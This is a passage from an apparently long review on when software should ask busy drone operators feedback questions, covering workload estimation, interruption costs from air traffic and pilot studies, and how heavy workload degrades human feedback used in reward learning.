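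The performance comparisons are not all fair, because taking over a job changed which jobs counted towards the score. The version that changed only communication avoids that problem, and it raised performance under overload from 0.56 to 0.72. However, the voice control accepted any speech as naming the right frequency, so the job may have become easier as well as better timed. When the software both took over jobs and changed communication, people kept their fuel tanks in range for 61% of the overloaded periods, compared with 68% without any help.

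The delayed alert is the closest thing here to a well-timed feedback question. Alerts could wait only 5 seconds because something was already wrong, but a question about search patterns could wait much longer.

A related method has also worked outside the laboratory, at least as a recording tool. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, used it on two trained commanders, who directed swarms of drones and ground robots through a virtual-reality headset at a US Army training site. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2% indicated overload. The commanders could not necessarily have answered questions the rest of the time, since a person can be fully occupied without being overloaded. The method also estimated visual workload from a model of the task, not from a sensor. Comparing two search patterns to answer a feedback question is mostly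 visual work, so the estimate would be weakest for the kind of workload the question adds most.

### Doing without sensors

To interpret its sensor readings, Heard and colleagues' software had to identify which job the person was doing, which it inferred from their last input. A simpler system would use the state of the tasks directly to estimate how busy the operator is. The survey software already records that the first drone is near a power line, that the fourth is low on battery, how many alerts are open, and whether any drone is taking off or landing.

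Unlike clicks, vehicle status records also show problems that the operator has missed. Cummings and Mitchell's operators often missed problems, so the system should decide when to ask questions based on what the drones need, whether or not the operator is responding.

Vogl and colleagues built a system of this type for 24 Army aviators using another version of the same simulator. They first modelled the workload of all 192 possible task combinations. During a session, the software looked up the current combination, calculated workload over the past 10 seconds, and forecast it 5 seconds ahead. When the workload score crossed a threshold, the software took over a task or suggested doing so. The researchers also collected heart and eye-tracking data from the aviators, but the software did not use these signals to decide when to act. The researchers considered it technically infeasible for now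 to turn such noisy signals into actions.

The experiment does not show that the simpler method works better, or even that it helps. All four versions of the software adapted to workload, so the experiment had no non-adaptive version for comparison. The forecasts also relied on a script of upcoming events, which a real drone operation would not have. Its flight plan and battery levels would make some busy periods predictable, but not those caused by gusts of wind.

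Some versions also showed the aviators a panel with their estimated workload and the thresholds. The researchers concluded from a combination of measures that this panel raised workload, although the individual measures didn't all agree. NASA-TLX scores averaged between 60 and 62 in every version, and pupils were less dilated with the panel than without it. Still, it seems unwise to give a busy operator one more display to watch.

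Some evidence from working operators suggests that ordinary records and body signals can give the same indication of how busy someone is. Zingale, Woroch and colleagues (2021), in *Optimization of Air Traffic Control Information Presentation*, ran a simulation with 16 current air traffic controllers. In heavier traffic, records such as handoffs between sectors showed that controllers were having more difficulty, and their pupils were larger. However, software could have distinguished the busy scenarios from the moderate ones just by counting the aircraft.

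The main evidence against relying on task records comes from *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025), an analysis of 35 experiments on automation that changes during use. Systems that responded to the operator's state produced the largest benefits, followed by those that responded to events and then those that responded to poor performance. The ranking compares studies with different tasks, so the trigger may not explain all of the difference. The systems were also deciding when to shift work between person and machine, and a mistake in that decision can leave someone suddenly in control of a vehicle. A mistimed feedback question is easier to ignore.

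Task records don't account for differences between operators. Three open alerts may be routine for an experienced operator and overwhelming for a new or tired one. Speech might supply some of the missing information without any equipment on the body, since many operators already use a radio. *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems* (2025) estimates the speech part of workload from audio, because an earlier method based on a model of the task could not capture differences between people.

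For timing feedback questions, it seems sensible to start with the task queue and the phase of the mission, which don't require the operator to wear a sensor. A wrong estimate usually only delays a question. Operators might well object to an employer recording their heartbeat or brain activity, so the benefit would have to justify doing so. A company could test a sensor, such as a pupil camera, by checking whether adding its data to the task records improves predictions of delayed mission actions or careless answers. If it doesn't, there is no reason to install the sensor.

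## What does one extra question cost the mission?

The utilisation figures for the flood survey included only the 8 seconds the operator spends answering a question. The operator also has to notice the question, leave the current task and get back into it afterwards, while the drones keep flying. Interruption cost is the total resulting loss of mission performance, time and effort, so it can be much larger than the answering time suggests.

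The closest evidence on how much one extra question harms the mission comes from simulator studies in which air traffic controllers answered brief questions while they worked. Experiments with people supervising robots and with airline pilots provide further evidence.

### From the alert to the return

Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003), in *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, set out the sequence of events in an interruption. For a feedback question, it would go like this:

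1. Alert. The message about search patterns appears, perhaps with a chime, and the operator notices it.
2. Disengagement. The operator finishes or sets aside the current task, such as moving the first drone clear of a power line. Researchers call the time between the alert and the start of the new task the interruption lag.
3. Answering. The operator compares the two patterns and clicks on one.
4. Return. The operator goes back to the first drone. The resumption lag is the time between the end of the interruption and the first action on the interrupted task.

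A question can take attention from the mission even if the operator never answers it, because noticing the alert takes a glance and a decision. A long interruption lag may do no harm, however. Office workers tend to reach a natural stopping point before they turn to an interruption, and an operator can do the same when the answer isn't urgent.

The resumption lag includes time the operator would have needed anyway to choose the next action, so Trafton and colleagues subtract the person's usual time between actions. If an operator normally acts every 4 seconds and takes 6 seconds to act after a question, the question has added 2 seconds.

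### Why it takes time to get back to a task

The usual explanation is the memory-for-goals account, which Altmann and Trafton (2002) developed by simulating how people solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which moving one disc often means postponing a plan to move another. A goal here is an intention to do something. Each goal in memory has a level of activation, and the most active one governs what the person does next. A simplified equation gives the activation that comes from using a goal:

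Activation = ln(n/√T)

Here n is the number of times the person has brought the goal to mind, and T is the number of seconds since they formed it. The goal's activation rises when they use it and decays when they don't.

Suppose the operator has spent 20 seconds getting the first drone away from the power line and has thought of that goal 10 times. The goal's activation is ln(10/√20) = 0.80. The operator then spends 8 seconds on the feedback question about search patterns and thinks of it 8 times. By the end, the drone goal's activation has decayed to ln(10/√28) = 0.64, while the question's is ln(8/√8) = 1.04. Because the question's activation is higher, the operator briefly keeps thinking about search patterns instead of the drone.

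A cue can close the gap. Seeing the power line on the map adds activation to any goal the operator associates with it. Preparation also helps. If the operator spends one second before the question rehearsing the next move, and brings it to mind six more times, the drone goal's activation will then be ln(16/√29) = 1.09, which puts it just ahead. The counts are invented, but Trafton and colleagues estimate that a second or two is enough to fix a goal in memory this way.

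An experiment tested the value of preparing for an interruption on 17 employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory, who planned simulated tank missions. The software switched them 30 times, for about half a minute each, to classifying aircraft and missile sites on a radar-like display. Eight people got an 8-second warning before each switch, during which they could look at the tank task but not work on it. The other nine got no warning.

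Participants talked aloud, so the researchers could tell when they were preparing. Those who were warned prepared for an average of 13.5 of the 30 interruptions, compared with 3.1 for the rest, and they more often noted what to do next than what they had just done. In the first session, the warning helped people return to their task about 4 seconds sooner, but the warning lasted twice that long. By the third session, it made no significant difference because people without warnings had learned to return faster. On average, participants still took slightly over a second longer than usual to act.

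That is encouraging for operators who answer questions regularly, but how quickly they resume supervising also depends on the question. *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) reports three experiments in which people took longer to resume a task after longer and more demanding interruptions. A question that requires the operator to watch two clips would therefore take longer to answer and longer to recover from than a simpler one.

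Planning a tank mission can also be paused, whereas drones keep flying while their operator is interrupted. A drone flying at 10 metres a second covers 120 metres during a 12-second interruption, and when the operator looks back, the picture that would have reminded them of their plan may be gone. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) found in puzzle experiments that people had more trouble retrieving a suspended goal when the visual cues had changed during the interruption.

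Remembering the goal may not be enough, because the situation can change during the interruption. The operator may have been about to move the drone left, but a gust has since carried it past the power line, and left is now the wrong way. An operator who immediately carried out the old plan would have a short resumption lag but make the wrong move. In supervisory control, a fast return is therefore good only if the first action fits the new situation.

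### Asking controllers how busy they are

Researchers have interrupted air traffic controllers with short questions since at least the 1980s, mostly to measure workload. In Instantaneous Self-Assessment (ISA), a light flashes at the controller's desk, usually every two minutes, and the controller presses one of five buttons. The scale runs from 1 (having nothing to do) to 5 (falling behind and losing track of the full picture). The light goes out after 20 seconds if the controller doesn't answer.

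The Air Traffic Workload Input Technique (ATWIT) works in much the same way. In the original version, controllers rate their workload at regular intervals from 1 to 10, where 1 and 2 mean that all tasks are complete, and 9 and 10 mean that they are likely to miss some. *Scale Size of the Air Traffic Workload Input Technique (ATWIT)* (Fincannon and Ahlstrom, 2014) combined 15 studies and found that these ratings had an average correlation of 0.85 with the number of aircraft the controller was handling. A seven-point version had a correlation of 0.73. The ratings evidently follow the traffic, so an aircraft count could often replace them.

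Answering an ISA question takes one button press and requires controllers to know only how they feel. Even a question this small can interfere with the main task. Tattersall and Foord (1996), in *An experimental evaluation of instantaneous self-assessment as a measure of workload*, had people follow a moving target on a screen with a joystick. Their tracking was worse during periods when they had to give ISA ratings, whether they spoke the answer or pressed a key. The ISA ratings agreed with ratings given after the task, with heart rate variability and with tracking performance. Even so, Tattersall and Foord concluded that the interference made the technique less useful than less intrusive measures.

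Joystick tracking is a severe test because any lapse immediately shows up as an error. A survey drone steers itself, so a second's inattention usually changes nothing. Ratings interfered less in simulated air traffic control. *Instantaneous Self Assessment (ISA)*, a reference page from the aviation safety site SKYbrary, describes a 1995 Eurocontrol comparison in which controllers' performance fell slightly when they entered ratings on a keyboard but not when they spoke them. A 1994 study by Jordan found no intrusion. The Eurocontrol comparison also covered SWAT, a technique in which the controller gives three ratings instead of one, and *Subjective Workload Assessment Technique (SWAT)* reports that it was more disruptive than ISA.

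These results suggest that two extra ratings are enough to make a difference, but they don't settle whether speaking is better than typing. Choosing between search patterns probably takes more thought than any of these tasks.

SKYbrary's page also says that controllers under pressure first delay their ratings until they have finished more urgent work, and at the busiest times stop giving them. This protects the traffic, and drone operators could protect their drones in the same way if they were free to ignore feedback questions. The page still recommends ISA in live operations only if a person triggers each request and takes responsibility for not distracting the controller.

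### Asking them about the traffic

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), a test of situation awareness, is a closer match to a feedback question because controllers have to look at the traffic and think about it. They might have to say how likely they are to turn a particular flight, or how many aircraft are descending towards an airport. The display stays visible and the traffic keeps moving. Before each question, controllers receive a "ready" signal, which they accept only when they have time.

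In *Optimizing Online Situation Awareness Probes in Air Traffic Management Tasks* (Strybel, Minakata and colleagues, 2009), seven students and nine retired controllers managed simulated traffic. Every three minutes, a message appeared beside the radar display with a sound, and the researchers withdrew the question if the participant didn't press the "ready" button within two minutes. After participants pressed it, they took an average of 9 to 16 seconds to answer, depending on the kind of question. The 8 seconds in the survey example may therefore be optimistic, even for an operator who has already agreed to answer.

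If the "ready" signal worked perfectly, it would solve much of the problem, since operators would take questions only when answering wouldn't interfere with their work. *The Effect of Situation Presence Assessment Method (SPAM) on Air Traffic Control* (Zhang, 2016) tested it on 16 air traffic students in a realistic simulator. Each student ran one 15-minute session with four spoken questions and another without any.

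Students issued significantly fewer commands to aircraft in the session with questions. On the graph, the number falls just after the "ready" signal and then recovers. Zhang left the answering time out of the count, so time spent talking doesn't fully explain the fall. Zhang concluded that the signal may not be enough to prevent interference.

The evidence for a fall after each question is weaker than it looks on the graph. A test of whether commands changed differently over time in the two sessions was not significant (p = 0.151), so the students may have issued fewer commands throughout the session with questions. Fewer commands can also mean tidier control. Students made an average of 2.75 errors with questions and 2.69 without, and aircraft spent about the same time in the sector. NASA-TLX workload scores rose from 48 to 53. The rise was not significant (p = 0.069), but 16 people are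 too few to rule out a real difference.

Zhang also reviews three earlier experiments, which all used a much simpler simulator and people with no air traffic training. In 2006, Durso and colleagues found no significant effect of SPAM questions on performance. Pierce and colleagues pointed out that all three performance measures were nevertheless worse with the questions. In their own 2008 experiment, people who answered questions handled fewer aircraft correctly and took longer to accept new ones. In 2012, Pierce found that people issued fewer commands between 7 and 21 seconds after the "ready" signal, and again handled fewer aircraft correctly. Neither of Pierce's experiments found a difference in workload ratings.

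*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) is the largest review, covering 243 studies. SPAM caused intrusiveness problems in 40% of the studies that Endsley checked for them. This figure counts studies, so it doesn't show what share of questions were intrusive or how much harm they did. The other 60% don't show that the questions were harmless, because small experiments can miss a real effect.

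Endsley found no such problem with a rival technique, SAGAT, in which researchers freeze the simulation and blank the screens before asking questions. Endsley developed SAGAT, so the result should be treated with some caution, but it fits the memory account because nothing changes while the controller is answering. In an earlier study, however, ten controllers rated SAGAT as more intrusive than SPAM. A drone company can't pause a flood during a live mission, so the SPAM results are the relevant ones there.

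### Questions during robot supervision

Robot supervisors face a similar choice between watching and answering. In Dahiya, Cai and colleagues' *On the Impact of Interruptions During Multi-Robot Supervision Tasks*, a University of Waterloo experiment from 2023, 39 people with no experience of the job watched video from either four or nine mobile robots. They had to report any robot that stopped, circled on the spot or kept turning from side to side. Each person did this for two minutes under each of three conditions:

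- In one session, nothing interrupted them.
- In another, notifications led to a related task, in which they watched a robot that might be faulty and answered questions about it.
- In the remaining session, notifications led to an unrelated task, which was to retype a short message to a colleague.

The number of robots had a large effect on performance, but the interruptions did not significantly affect the share of faults people reported or how quickly they reported them. The interruptions did raise people's workload ratings, and messages raised them more than robot questions did. People also found it harder to resume watching after a message, by an average of 3.2 points on a 20-point scale.

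The response times leave out any delay during the interruption itself. If a robot developed a fault while someone was typing a message, Dahiya and colleagues started the clock only when the person returned. This is a fair way to test whether people watch less well after an interruption, but a drone could still drift for 12 seconds while its operator compares search patterns. The share of faults reported is better evidence that the interruptions did little harm. However, Dahiya and colleagues suggest that performance may have held up because people could identify a fault from what a robot was doing at that moment, with little to remember. The survey operator also has to remember plans for four drones.

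A feedback question falls somewhere between the two kinds of interruption. It concerns the drones, but a question about last week's flight may feel as unrelated to the current mission as a message to a colleague. A question about a pattern that a drone has just flown might therefore be easier on the operator.

Mannem, Macke and colleagues studied questions from a robot in the same room in *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023). Thirty people aged 18 to 22 each memorised ten words, walked to a workstation and wrote down what they remembered. A robot brought the pen, and in 15 of the 16 trials it stopped to ask where they were going. The exchange took about 5 seconds.

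People remembered about 75% of the words whether or not the robot asked a question, but they rated it as significantly less helpful when it did. They found it more distracting when it asked the open question "What station are you going to?" or when it asked from five metres away, but the differences in ratings were often less than one point out of five.

The unchanged memory scores are limited evidence, because the trial without a question always came first, and fatigue or practice could have affected the comparison in either direction. Mannem and colleagues also suggest that the memory task may not have been sensitive enough to show a difference. Participants gave their ratings without ever seeing their answers make a difference, because a hidden operator made the robot fetch the right pen whatever they answered. Operators who answer feedback questions may be in a similar position, since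 any improvement comes in later missions.

### Interruptions on the flight deck

Airline pilots are used to interruptions, and their work on a modern aircraft is mostly supervisory. In *Effects of Modality on Interrupted Flight Deck Performance*, Latorella (1998) had 14 working airline pilots fly approaches in a NASA simulator. An air traffic instruction, delivered by voice or as text, interrupted them while they were listening to a recorded airport report or reading a status page. They had to acknowledge the instruction and then enter a new approach into the flight computer.

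| Pilot's current task | Instruction arrived as | Time to acknowledge | Further delay before starting | Errors in the interrupted procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listening | Voice | 11.9 s | 12.0 s | 0.96 |
| Listening | Text | 14.7 s | 23.7 s | 0.29 |
| Reading | Voice | 7.9 s | 10.2 s | 0.39 |
| Reading | Text | 9.9 s | 11.0 s | 0.21 |

Pilots averaged more than twice as many errors per interruption when a voice interrupted them while they were listening as in any other combination. When text arrived while they were listening, they waited about twice as long before acting on it. That delay would be a problem for an air traffic instruction but not for a feedback question, which can wait until the radio goes quiet.

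Latorella's results only partly support theories of attention that predict people cope better when two tasks use different senses. Those theories might lead a designer to have a question read aloud to an operator who is watching a map. But pilots made the most mistakes in carrying out a new instruction when it arrived by voice while they were reading, and voice instructions also lengthened the whole sequence of tasks. Text stays on the screen, so a pilot can finish one thing before turning to the other. For the survey operator, who listens to a radio and watches a map, a silent message that stays in a corner of the screen looks like the safest choice. Latorella tested only 14 pilots and used a significance threshold of 0.10, looser than the usual 0.05, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

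### Tools that replay what the operator missed

Another way to reduce the disruption from a question is to help the operator catch up afterwards. Some tools remind people what they were doing, but a supervisor mainly needs to know what has changed. In 2005, St. John and colleagues found that a written list of recent events helped people more than a video replay, which tended to slow them down because they had to watch it to find out what had happened.

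In *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Scott, Mercier and colleagues tried to improve on the replay. Their display marked each event with an icon on a timeline, and clicking an icon showed the map at that moment. One version could also replay part of the mission at about ten times normal speed. Nine students supervised four simulated drones and left the room six times, for about two minutes each time.

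Those with either version of the tool detected 90% of the events they had missed, compared with 75% for those without it, but they did not recover significantly faster. They tended to be quicker with the tool after complicated changes, but it seemed to slow them down after simple ones, since they read the timeline before doing something already obvious from the map. Several found the timeline cluttered. Only three people used each version of the display, so this is weak evidence at best.

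A later version of the idea did much better. Sasangohar (2009), in *Improving Interruption Recovery in Human-Supervisory Control (HSC)*, tested a timeline that showed only four kinds of event, such as an attack on the convoy that the drones were protecting. Twenty-four people, half of them with military training, played the commander of a drone team, and each worked both with and without the timeline. After two minutes on a map puzzle, they took an average of 9.8 seconds to recover with the timeline and 28.0 seconds without it.

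The difference between the two experiments may come from the shorter list of events, the larger number of participants or the different task. Whatever the reason, the interruptions lasted two minutes, much longer than a feedback question should take. An operator who spends 10 seconds reviewing a timeline after a 10-second question has doubled the length of the interruption. For short questions, it would probably help more to keep the live map in view and highlight any drone whose status changes while the question is open. A replay would be more useful when the operator has been away for longer, for instance to deal with an emergency on one drone.

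### Small costs and rare failures

Some of these effects show up in performance. People tracked a target less accurately while rating their workload, Pierce's untrained participants handled fewer simulated aircraft correctly when they also had to answer questions, and pilots made more mistakes when a voice interrupted their listening. Others appear only as effort or annoyance, as with the supervisors at Waterloo and the people whose robot kept asking where they were going. These matter too, because operators can often keep performance steady by working harder, which leaves them less capacity when two drones need help at once. In Pierce's experiments, performance got worse but workload ratings didn't change, so a company can't rely on operators to report the harm either.

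The most serious effect of an extra question may not appear in any of these experiments. *Cockpit Interruptions and Distractions* notes that airline crews mostly handle competing tasks efficiently, but that preoccupation with one task is among their more common errors. In December 1972, the crew of an L-1011 airliner became absorbed in a faulty landing-gear light. They did not notice that someone had accidentally disengaged the autopilot, and the aircraft crashed. Sasangohar describes a Northwest Airlines crew who never finished their preflight checklist after an air traffic controller interrupted them. They took off with the flaps in the wrong position and crashed.

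An average can hide failures like these almost completely. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 feedback questions don't affect the survey, but during the remaining one the operator misses a drifting drone and spends ten minutes recovering it. The average loss is only 0.6 seconds per question, but at 25 questions an hour, the operator loses ten minutes every 40 hours of flying. In the worst case, the drone could hit the power line.

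Experiments of the usual size would probably miss rare serious failures. Zhang's students answered 64 questions between them. If one question in 1,000 caused a serious failure, there would be about a 94% chance of no failures in 64 questions. Even if the rate were one in 25, that chance would be about 7%. The existing studies are therefore reasonable evidence that a brief question usually takes an operator a few seconds and some effort, but they can't show that it is safe to ask one while a drone is near a power line.

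## How does a heavy workload change the answers?

An operator may keep the drones safe during a question by giving the question less thought. The answer still arrives, and the software still learns from it. It can be worse than a careful answer in four ways:

- Random error: the operator sometimes picks the worse pattern, with no consistent direction to the mistakes.
- Systematic bias: the mistakes lean one way, such as towards whichever option the screen already highlights.
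- Delay: the operator reacts late, so the software attaches the feedback to the wrong action.
- Coarser judgement: the operator marks a flight "bad" when, with more time, they would have said which turn was wrong and what to do instead.

Apparently, no published experiment has tested how people's reward feedback changes when their main task is made harder. The evidence comes from people who taught a system with little else to do, and from people who made other kinds of decisions while distracted, so most conclusions about busy operators are inferences.

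Two experiments come close to answering this question. In one, reported in *Human Factors in Interactive Online Machine Learning*, Tegen, Davidsson and Persson had 18 volunteers teach software to tell cats from dogs. The volunteers saw one picture at a time, then three, six and finally nine, and always had four seconds to label the set. Their labels were fairly accurate with one or three pictures, less accurate with six and least accurate with nine. But labelling was their only task, so the experiment shows the effect of too much feedback, not of a competing job. Tegen and colleagues suggested adding a second task in future work.

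In the virtual reality experiment reported in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026), 44 people had the main job of sorting crates that a robot delivered and took away. They also pressed thumbs up or thumbs down to say whether the robot had kept enough distance from others. The sorting was equally hard for everyone, so the results can't show how feedback changes as the main job gets busier.

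### Random error

Operators with a heavy workload have less attention to spare for comparing two search patterns, so their choices become closer to random. In the preference formula, this corresponds to a lower value of b, the reliability parameter.

A heavy workload probably harms some comparisons more than others. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are nearly equal from those that are hard because the difference is difficult to see. If operators choose the strips half the time and the spiral half the time, the two may be equally good. Or the spiral may have left a serious gap that is visible only when the operator zooms in, which a busy operator doesn't do. Standard reward learning treats both cases as a small difference in reward.

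People make some errors even without a heavy workload. In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (2023), 90 people judged a robot reaching for a button, and their feedback was inconsistent whether they gave scores or good/bad ratings. The best evidence on the effect of a distraction comes from research on decisions about money and risk. The meta-analysis *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* links lower cognitive ability to more mistakes, and a second task should have a similar effect because it uses up some of a person's capacity.

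The meta-analysis also describes how random error can look like a change of preference. Suppose the operator normally chooses the faster of two patterns 80% of the time but guesses when overloaded. The operator then chooses the faster pattern only 50% of the time and seems to have become more cautious.

One study suggests that a teacher's mental capacity affects what a system learns. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues had 50 people train software agents to bowl, find treasure in a maze and play hide-and-seek. For ten minutes per game, participants moved a mouse to show how well the agent was doing. The 15 people with the highest scores on six short cognitive tests trained better agents than the group as a whole. Tests of mentally rotating and fitting shapes best predicted how well the agents did, and those skills may matter for judging routes on a map. However, the study compared different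 people, who may also have differed in motivation or gaming experience, so it doesn't show that the same person teaches worse when busy.

### Systematic bias

The simplest bias is toward leaving things as they are. Altmann, Grunewald and Radbruch (2019), in *Passive Choices and Cognitive Spillovers*, found in experiments that people more often fail to make an active choice when their cognitive resources are scarce. In the cats-and-dogs experiment, the software highlighted its guess once it had learned enough to make one. If the volunteer didn't change the guess in time, the software recorded it as the volunteer's label. A busy teacher would therefore confirm many of the software's mistakes without looking at them.

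People may also lean towards approval when software prompts them. In the crate experiment, 93% of answers were positive when the software asked after every third crate, compared with 78% when people chose when to give feedback. The answers people volunteered also more closely matched their later ratings of how safe they had felt. Coroiu and colleagues give two other possible reasons for the positive answers. The prompt came just as the robot completed a delivery, and a safety stop always prevented collisions, so the distance was in a sense always "sufficient".

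A distraction can also change how much risk people accept. In *Cognitive load and prefrontal neuromodulation shape exploration, risk-taking, and information seeking*, people chose the risky option 42.8% of the time while also answering trivia questions, compared with 50.6% without them. Guessing would normally move the share towards 50%, but among participants who received only sham brain stimulation, it fell from 37.7% to 30.1%, so guessing probably doesn't fully explain the drop. Other experiments have found the opposite effect or none, so a designer can't correct for workload by assuming that it makes operators more cautious by a fixed amount.

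Other biases appear even when people have nothing else to do. In *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020) ran six online trials with 900 participants, who rated software agents playing Atari games. People gave a middling agent lower ratings if they had just watched an expert one, and higher ratings if they had just watched a beginner. This contrast effect appeared in all three games, but it was not significant when the agent being rated was close to expert level.

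Ramesh and colleagues then trained agents with simulated teachers that became stricter as the agent improved, and performance fell by up to 98%. That figure depends on how the researchers programmed the teachers, and some milder teachers improved the scores. In Breakout, a game of knocking out bricks, the average score was 24.2 with unbiased rewards, 0.3 with the harshest teacher and 40.9 with one of the mildest.

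Expectations also affect corrections. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people watched a robot arm place coloured shapes in matching holes and pushed it towards the right hole when they thought it needed help. Each person saw 64 attempts. Without help, the less competent robot would have failed at 48 of them and the more competent one at 16.

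| | Poor robot | Good robot |
|---|---|---|
| Needed corrections that people did not make | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successful attempts that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |

The researchers had predicted the reverse, expecting people to trust the good robot and step in less. They suggest that people held the good robot to a high standard and gave the poor one the benefit of the doubt. A drone fleet that learned from such corrections would get too little correction early on, when it needs the most, and too much once it had improved.

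Participants in the study had no second task, but the poor robot needed three times as many corrections as the other, and each correction meant pushing a robot arm. Participants may therefore have missed some corrections because of the effort or fatigue, rather than because they had low expectations. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It seems plausible that a busy operator would rely more on expectations, because checking each flight against the mission's requirements takes time, but nobody seems to have tested this.

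### Delay

Scores people give during a flight always arrive a little late. Knox, Glass and colleagues reason in *How humans teach agents* that feedback lags behind an action only by the time a person needs to judge it and respond, so the software can credit each score to a short window of recent actions. This worked well in their version of Tetris, a falling-blocks game, because people had the whole time one piece was falling to judge where the agent had put the last one.

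Faster tasks require an estimate of the lag between an action and the person's feedback on it. Zhang and colleagues shifted all feedback two seconds earlier in bowling and one second earlier in the other games, based on preliminary trials on themselves. An earlier method, Deep TAMER, spreads each press over the actions taken 0.2 to 4 seconds before it.

A busy operator's lag is probably longer and less regular. Operators in Robinson and colleagues' search missions, for example, took longer to look at a robot's report when they were also directing the robots, although those reports could wait.

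Suppose a drone drifts towards a tree and swerves clear two seconds later. A calm operator presses "bad" one second after the drift begins. The software subtracts one second from the time of the press and correctly penalises the drift. A busy operator presses the button three seconds after the drift begins. The software still subtracts one second, so it penalises the swerve, and the drone learns to avoid the manoeuvre that kept it from hitting the tree.

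If the operator's lag varies unpredictably, the software will spread each piece of feedback over many actions and learn slowly. If the lag is consistently longer than the software assumes, the software will attribute feedback to the wrong actions, and the drone will learn the wrong behavior. Recording when the drone performed each action helps only if the software also has a good estimate of the operator's lag at that moment.

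### Coarser judgements

Detailed feedback takes time. In *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024), Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues showed people six 20-second videos of a robot arm making salad, four of which contained mistakes. One group of 32 could rate part of the video as good or bad, or choose an instruction such as "move to left". When the robot made a mistake, this group gave instructions more often, picked out a shorter part of the video and spent longer on their feedback. Another 30 people typed their comments. They wrote more about mistakes but did not take significantly longer.

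The study's participants had as much time as they wanted. A busy operator would probably just rate the whole flight "good" or "bad". This would probably lose the most detail after mistakes, when people otherwise give the most. A choice among the study's seven instructions can carry up to 2.8 bits of information, compared with one bit for a choice between good and bad.

However, a coarse answer isn't always a sign of haste. More people chose "bad" when the robot added dishwasher pods to the salad than when it made other mistakes. One explained that the robot lacked a concept that movement instructions couldn't teach. Software that treated every short answer as careless would discount sensible judgements like this one.

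### What a hurried answer is worth

For random error, it is possible to calculate how much information a less reliable answer loses. Suppose that the two options are equally likely to be the better one before the operator answers, and that the operator is right with probability p. The answer then carries this many bits:

Information = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The matching value of b, for a reward difference of 1, is ln(p/(1 − p)).

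| Chance of a right answer | Information | b | Answers that carry as much as one 90% answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 2.20 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.28 bits | 1.39 | 1.9 |
| 70% | 0.12 bits | 0.85 | 4.5 |
| 60% | 0.03 bits | 0.41 | 18 |

If a heavy workload lowers an operator's accuracy from 90% to 70%, it takes about four and a half hurried answers to provide as much information as one careful answer. Even if each hurried answer took 4 seconds instead of 8, the operator would spend 18 seconds answering instead of 8, and would be interrupted four or five times instead of once. When answers are already unreliable, halving b roughly quadruples the number of answers the software needs, because the information in each answer falls with the square of b, as Xing shows.

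The exchange rate assumes that the software combines many answers efficiently. If it instead asked the same question repeatedly and took a majority vote, it would need nine answers, each with a 70% chance of being correct, to reach 90% accuracy.

### Why more answers don't remove a bias

Suppose the strips are better than the spiral, and the operator picks them 90% of the time when looking. In a busy period, the operator looks at only half the questions and guesses on the rest. The operator then picks the strips on 45% of all questions by looking and on another 25% by guessing, or 70% in total. After 100 answers, the software will almost certainly rank the strips first.

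Now suppose the software highlights the spiral, and the operator accepts it instead of guessing. The strips then win only 45% of the time. With 100 answers, the software might still rank the patterns correctly by luck. With 10,000, it will almost certainly rank the spiral higher, because more data makes the 45% estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias caused by the highlighting.

Highlighting each pattern half the time at random would fix this. Operators would choose the strips 45% of the time when the spiral was highlighted and 95% when the strips were, which averages 70%. The bias would become random error, which more answers can reduce. Highlighting nothing would be simpler. But designers can't randomise away every bias. If busy operators favour whichever pattern looks quicker, for example, changing its position on the screen won't help.

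### One b for calm and busy periods

If workload lowered b by the same amount for every comparison, the software would still rank the patterns correctly, but it would underestimate the differences between them. The ranking can be wrong when operators make some comparisons mostly in busy periods.

An example adapted from Xing has three search patterns, with true rewards of 2 for strips, 1 for a spiral and 0 for a zigzag. The operator uses strips mainly over flooded towns, where there are many other tasks to do, so comparisons involving strips come at busy times.

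| Comparison | Workload | b | How often the operator picks the better pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strips or spiral | Busy | 0.3 | 57% |
| Strips or zigzag | Busy | 0.3 | 65% |
| Spiral or zigzag | Calm | 2 | 88% |

The operator picks the better pattern more than half the time in every comparison. But if each comparison is equally common and the software assumes a single b of 1, it gives the zigzag a reward of 0, the strips 1.11 and the spiral 1.24. The spiral's clear win in calm conditions outweighs the strips' narrow wins in busy ones, so the planner will choose the spiral. Collecting more answers in the same conditions won't change this.

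The software can sometimes detect the inconsistency. With a single b and no bias, the log-odds of each choice, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal b times the reward difference, so they must add up to zero around any loop of comparisons. Going from strips to spiral to zigzag and back to strips gives 0.3 + 2 − 0.6 = 1.7. Xing found sums further from zero than chance would explain in votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. A nonzero sum could come from workload or something else, such as a bias. If b falls equally for all comparisons, the sum stays at zero and the software can't detect the change this way.

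### Letting b depend on workload

The natural remedy is to give the software a lower b for busy periods. In the example, it would recover the rewards of 2, 1 and 0 exactly if it had the correct values of 0.3 and 2, but those values are hard to find.

The software needs an estimate of workload that doesn't come from the answers, such as the number of open alerts. It also needs answers to the same comparisons in calm and busy periods, because choices reveal only the product of b and the reward difference. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) points out that a value of b therefore means nothing until the scale of the rewards is fixed. The software can set b to 1 for calm periods and measure the busy b relative to that. For the operator who preferred the strips to the spiral in 88% of calm comparisons and 62% of busy ones, the busy b would be about 0.25.

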